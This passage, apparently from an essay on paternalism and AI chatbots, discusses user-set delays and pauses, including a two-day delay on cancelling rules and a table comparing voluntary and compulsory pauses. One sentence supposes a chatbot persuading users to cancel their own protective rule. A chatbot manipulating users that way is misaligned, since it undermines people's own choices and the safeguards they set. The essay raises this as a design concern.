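The accountant could avoid much of this by making his own rule, so no regulator would have to guess what he really wants. In January, long before he talks to the chatbot, he might set his email program to hold anything he writes to his manager after ten at night until the next morning. In Frankfurt's terms, he would be acting on a second-order volition, because he does not want late-night anger to determine what he sends.

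But he can change his mind about the rule too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her rule was useless, and if it refuses, her earlier request overrides her current one.

One compromise is to let people cancel a rule at any time but delay the cancellation by two days. A craving will usually have passed by then, and someone who has really changed their mind only has to wait two days. A chatbot might also persuade them to cancel the rule, so the setting should be one the chatbot cannot change.

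Voluntary friction spares people who do not want it, and its value depends on who signs up. The earlier example can show this, without the users whom the chatbot helped. Suppose that 20% of users turn the pause on. If misled users are no more likely to do so than anyone else, both benefits and costs fall to a fifth of what they were. If half of the misled users turn it on, the group consists of 5% of all users who are misled and 15% who are not:

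| Who has the pause | Net result per user if it reverses 14% of errors | Net result per user if it reverses 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +$0.25 | −$0.20 |
| A random 20% | +$0.05 | −$0.04 |
| 20% that includes half of the misled users | +$0.28 | +$0.05 |

With good self-selection, the voluntary pause does slightly better than the compulsory one in the first case, and in the second it produces a gain where the compulsory pause produces a loss. But it leaves half of the misled users unprotected. Such good selection is also unlikely, because few people expect a chatbot to mislead them, whereas people who worry about late-night emails know their own weakness.

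In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. He would consider mandates, even to protect people from their own mistakes, if the evidence were very strong. Evidence for a compulsory pause would have to show that it leads people to reverse enough bad decisions and few good ones.

A pause that is on by default falls between the two. It reaches people who never thought about the risk, and those who find it useless can turn it off. The accountant might do so on the evening he decides to resign, so switching off the pause could also be delayed by two days.
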